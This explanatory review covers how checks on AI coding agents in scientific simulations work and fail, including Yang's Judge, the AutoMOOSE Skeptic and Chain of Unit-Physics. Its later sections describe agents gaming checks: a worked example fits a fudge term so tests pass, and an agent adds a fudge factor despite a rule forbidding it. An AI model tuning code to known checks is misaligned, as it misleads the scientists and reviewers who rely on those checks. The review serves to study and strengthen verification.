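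Of the 134 cases, Yang used 12 to design the Judge, so success on those means little, and another 50 are inputs written to make the system fail. The best evidence comes from the other 72, which 12 outside scientists submitted from their own research and an independent coordinator collected before any were run. The system succeeded on 64 of these tasks with the Judge and 38 without it. Of the eight that failed with the Judge, the Judge rejected five, two ran out of memory, and one produced a wrong answer. With only 72 tasks, the true rate of wrong answers could still be over 7%.

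The overall figure of 42% is harder to interpret. Based on the percentages for the other groups, only about 17 of the 50 tricky inputs (34%) failed silently without the Judge, compared with 47% of the scientists' ordinary tasks. This is odd because the tricky inputs were chosen to cause trouble.

Some of the improvement in the comparison may also come from extra attempts rather than the Judge's checks, because the system can try again up to three times when the Judge rejects a design. A fairer control would have allowed the same number of retries with only generic feedback. Yang, the sole author, founded the company that develops the system and acknowledges this as a significant conflict of interest. Three researchers elsewhere reproduced the results for the 12 design problems.

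The Judge adds about 12% to the running time on average, whereas Yang estimates that a person would need two to four hours per problem to do the same checks. The two remaining silent failures involved physics with more than one possible outcome. For instance, a column under a critical load can stay straight or buckle, and a program can compute the wrong outcome without violating the equations.

None of this shows that the Judge would catch a fudge factor. The Judge doesn't check where a constant came from or refit it on other data, so a tuned dimensionless multiplier that is consistent with the conservation laws would pass.

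### A falsifying agent for simulated metals

*AutoMOOSE* (Manna, Chan and Sankaranarayanan, 2026) describes a system that sets up and runs simulations of materials. One of its agents, the Skeptic, tries to refute each finished result. The main application simulates heated copper, in which small crystals, or grains, merge into fewer, larger ones. The Skeptic checks that the run finished, that it began with the requested number of grains, that the number never rises, and that one divided by that number increases linearly over time, as theory predicts, with an R² of at least 0.90.

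Of 25 tasks, 15 met all the benchmark's success criteria, and the Skeptic accepted exactly those 15. This agreement is weak evidence that the Skeptic is reliable, because the two sets of criteria could hardly have given different results. Both required a finished run, a falling number of grains and an R² of at least 0.90.

The Skeptic can reject good simulations. Manna and colleagues compared their system with input files written by people, using 15 grains. The human-written runs had an R² of 0.750 at 450 kelvin and 0.804 at 600 kelvin, so both would have failed. At 450 kelvin only two grains disappeared, which makes a staircase instead of a line.

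It can also accept wrong constants. The mobility of the boundaries between grains determines how fast the grains merge, so doubling it makes the line twice as steep but no less straight. Four of the 25 tasks tested this by accident, because a fault in the system gave them placeholder values instead of copper's properties. According to the results table, the number of grains fell in all four, and three had an R² of at least 0.90. They failed only because they didn't finish. Elsewhere, Manna and colleagues attribute the failure to a solver that broke down at its first step, which is hard to reconcile with the table. A placeholder closer to the true value might have let the runs finish and pass.

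The system's checks are stricter for a second application, in which an alloy of iron and chromium separates into two phases. Chromium can't appear or vanish, so the Skeptic allows its total to drift by no more than one part in 100,000. The total drifted by about 0.6 parts in 100,000 in the simulation.

Manna and colleagues also ran a test with a known answer. They set the simulations' activation energy, which determines how strongly heat speeds up the merging, to 0.230 electronvolts and tried to recover that value from the output. With 15 grains they got 0.296, and the human-written files gave 0.267. They got 0.228 only after 1,000 runs with more grains. This close match is good evidence that the software handles temperature correctly, but it can't show that 0.230 is right for copper. The 15-grain result shows that a known-answer test can appear to fail because the simulation is too small.

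### Physics tests written by experts

In Sharma and Raman (2025), *Chain of Unit-Physics*, a human expert writes the checks before the agents write any code. The task was to calculate how long a hot mixture of hydrogen and air takes to ignite. Typical checks for a reactor like this are that the gas fractions add up to 1, pressure, density and temperature obey the gas law, every quantity stays within its physical range, the nitrogen stays constant, and the units are right.

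The system succeeded in four of five runs. Its code matched a human expert's to within about 0.003% on average, and in one case a check exposed an unsuitable set of chemical reactions. Five commercial models and agents failed the same task. One, Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced a temperature of −56,199 kelvin, which the check on physical ranges would have caught.

Sharma and Raman didn't run their system without the expert's checks, so the experiment can't show how much the checks contributed. The system also wrote several candidate programs in parallel, ran them and revised them over five or six rounds.

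The listed checks would also miss one of the errors that Sharma and Raman found most serious. Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the constant-pressure energy equation for a gas whose volume was supposed to be constant. The fractions would still add up to 1 and the gas law would still hold. Checking that the internal energy stays constant would expose the error.

A tolerance can also be too strict. The paper requires the fractions to add up to 1 within 10⁻¹⁶. In ordinary double precision, the closest number below 1 differs from 1 by more than that, so a correct program would fail the check whenever rounding shifted the sum at all.

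### A scale for trust

In *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research*, Barnes (2026) proposes a six-level scale for results that involve AI. At the lowest level, a person has verified the results and the files are under version control. At the highest, the files, their history and the prompts are public, and independent researchers have regenerated the analysis.

Barnes states that the scale doesn't measure whether results are accurate. A cosmology code that contained α = 0.27 could reach the top level, because everyone who reran it would get the same wrong curves. The recorded prompts and history would still help, because a reader could see from them that the number came from a search.

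Barnes also recommends breaking the code on purpose, for example by changing a "less than" to a "greater than", and checking that at least one test fails. Programmers call this mutation testing, and it comes close to measuring the tests' severity directly. *ASCEND* did much the same by planting defects in correct code.

For the pendulum program, though, the result would be falsely reassuring. All twenty tests fail if the multiplier changes from 1.031 to 1.05, or if the square root becomes a cube root, which makes the suite look excellent. But the program contains nothing about the angle, so no change to the existing code can reveal that the angle is missing.

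### When the agent knows the check

A check that an agent knows about can become another target. Suppose the reviewer adds tests at 10 and 90 degrees. No single multiplier can pass at both, but the agent can replace 1.031 with:

1 + bθ₀²

A search finds that b = 0.0715 works. The new program passes at 10, 40 and 90 degrees and at every angle in between, but at 150 degrees its period is 15% too short.

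The added tests improved the program, which is now accurate to about 0.5% from 0 to 90 degrees, but b is still a fudge factor. The theory gives b as 1/16, or 0.0625, for small swings and adds further terms for larger ones. Refitting b gives 0.063 at 10 degrees and 0.073 at 90. This drift is much smaller than before and easier to mistake for noise.

Repeated attempts make the problem worse even if nobody intends to cheat. AutoMOOSE can revise a rejected run up to three times, for example by simulating a longer period when the line isn't straight enough. If a wrong simulation had a 10% chance of passing on each independent attempt, its chance of passing at least once in four attempts would be 1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%. Manna and colleagues limit the danger by keeping a log and allowing changes only to settings such as the time step and the mesh, not to the physical constants.

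There is little evidence on how often agents tune to known checks. Nguyen's agent had a written rule against fudge factors and added one anyway, so knowing about a check doesn't guarantee an agent will respect its purpose. In *SWE-bench Science*, even the best agent scored much lower on hidden tests than on the ones it could see. Some of that gap may come from tuning to the visible tests and some from honest but incomplete repairs.

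Other results are more encouraging. Sharma and Raman's agents had the expert's checks in their instructions and revised their code until it passed. The code also agreed with a human-written program that wasn't among those checks. Yang's system also revised rejected designs, and the outside scientists judged the results against their own answers. In both cases, working towards the checks seems to have improved the programs, not just helped them pass.

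None of these studies compared agents that knew the checks with agents that didn't. Someone could make this comparison by giving half the agents the list of checks and then testing all of them under conditions none had seen.

A reviewer can choose the test conditions at random after the agent has committed its code. The agent can't tune a constant to one angle if it doesn't know which angle will be tested, so its code has to be accurate over the whole range. The program with b = 0.0715 would pass this test at any angle from 0 to 90 degrees, so the reviewer would still have to ask where b came from to find out that it was fitted.
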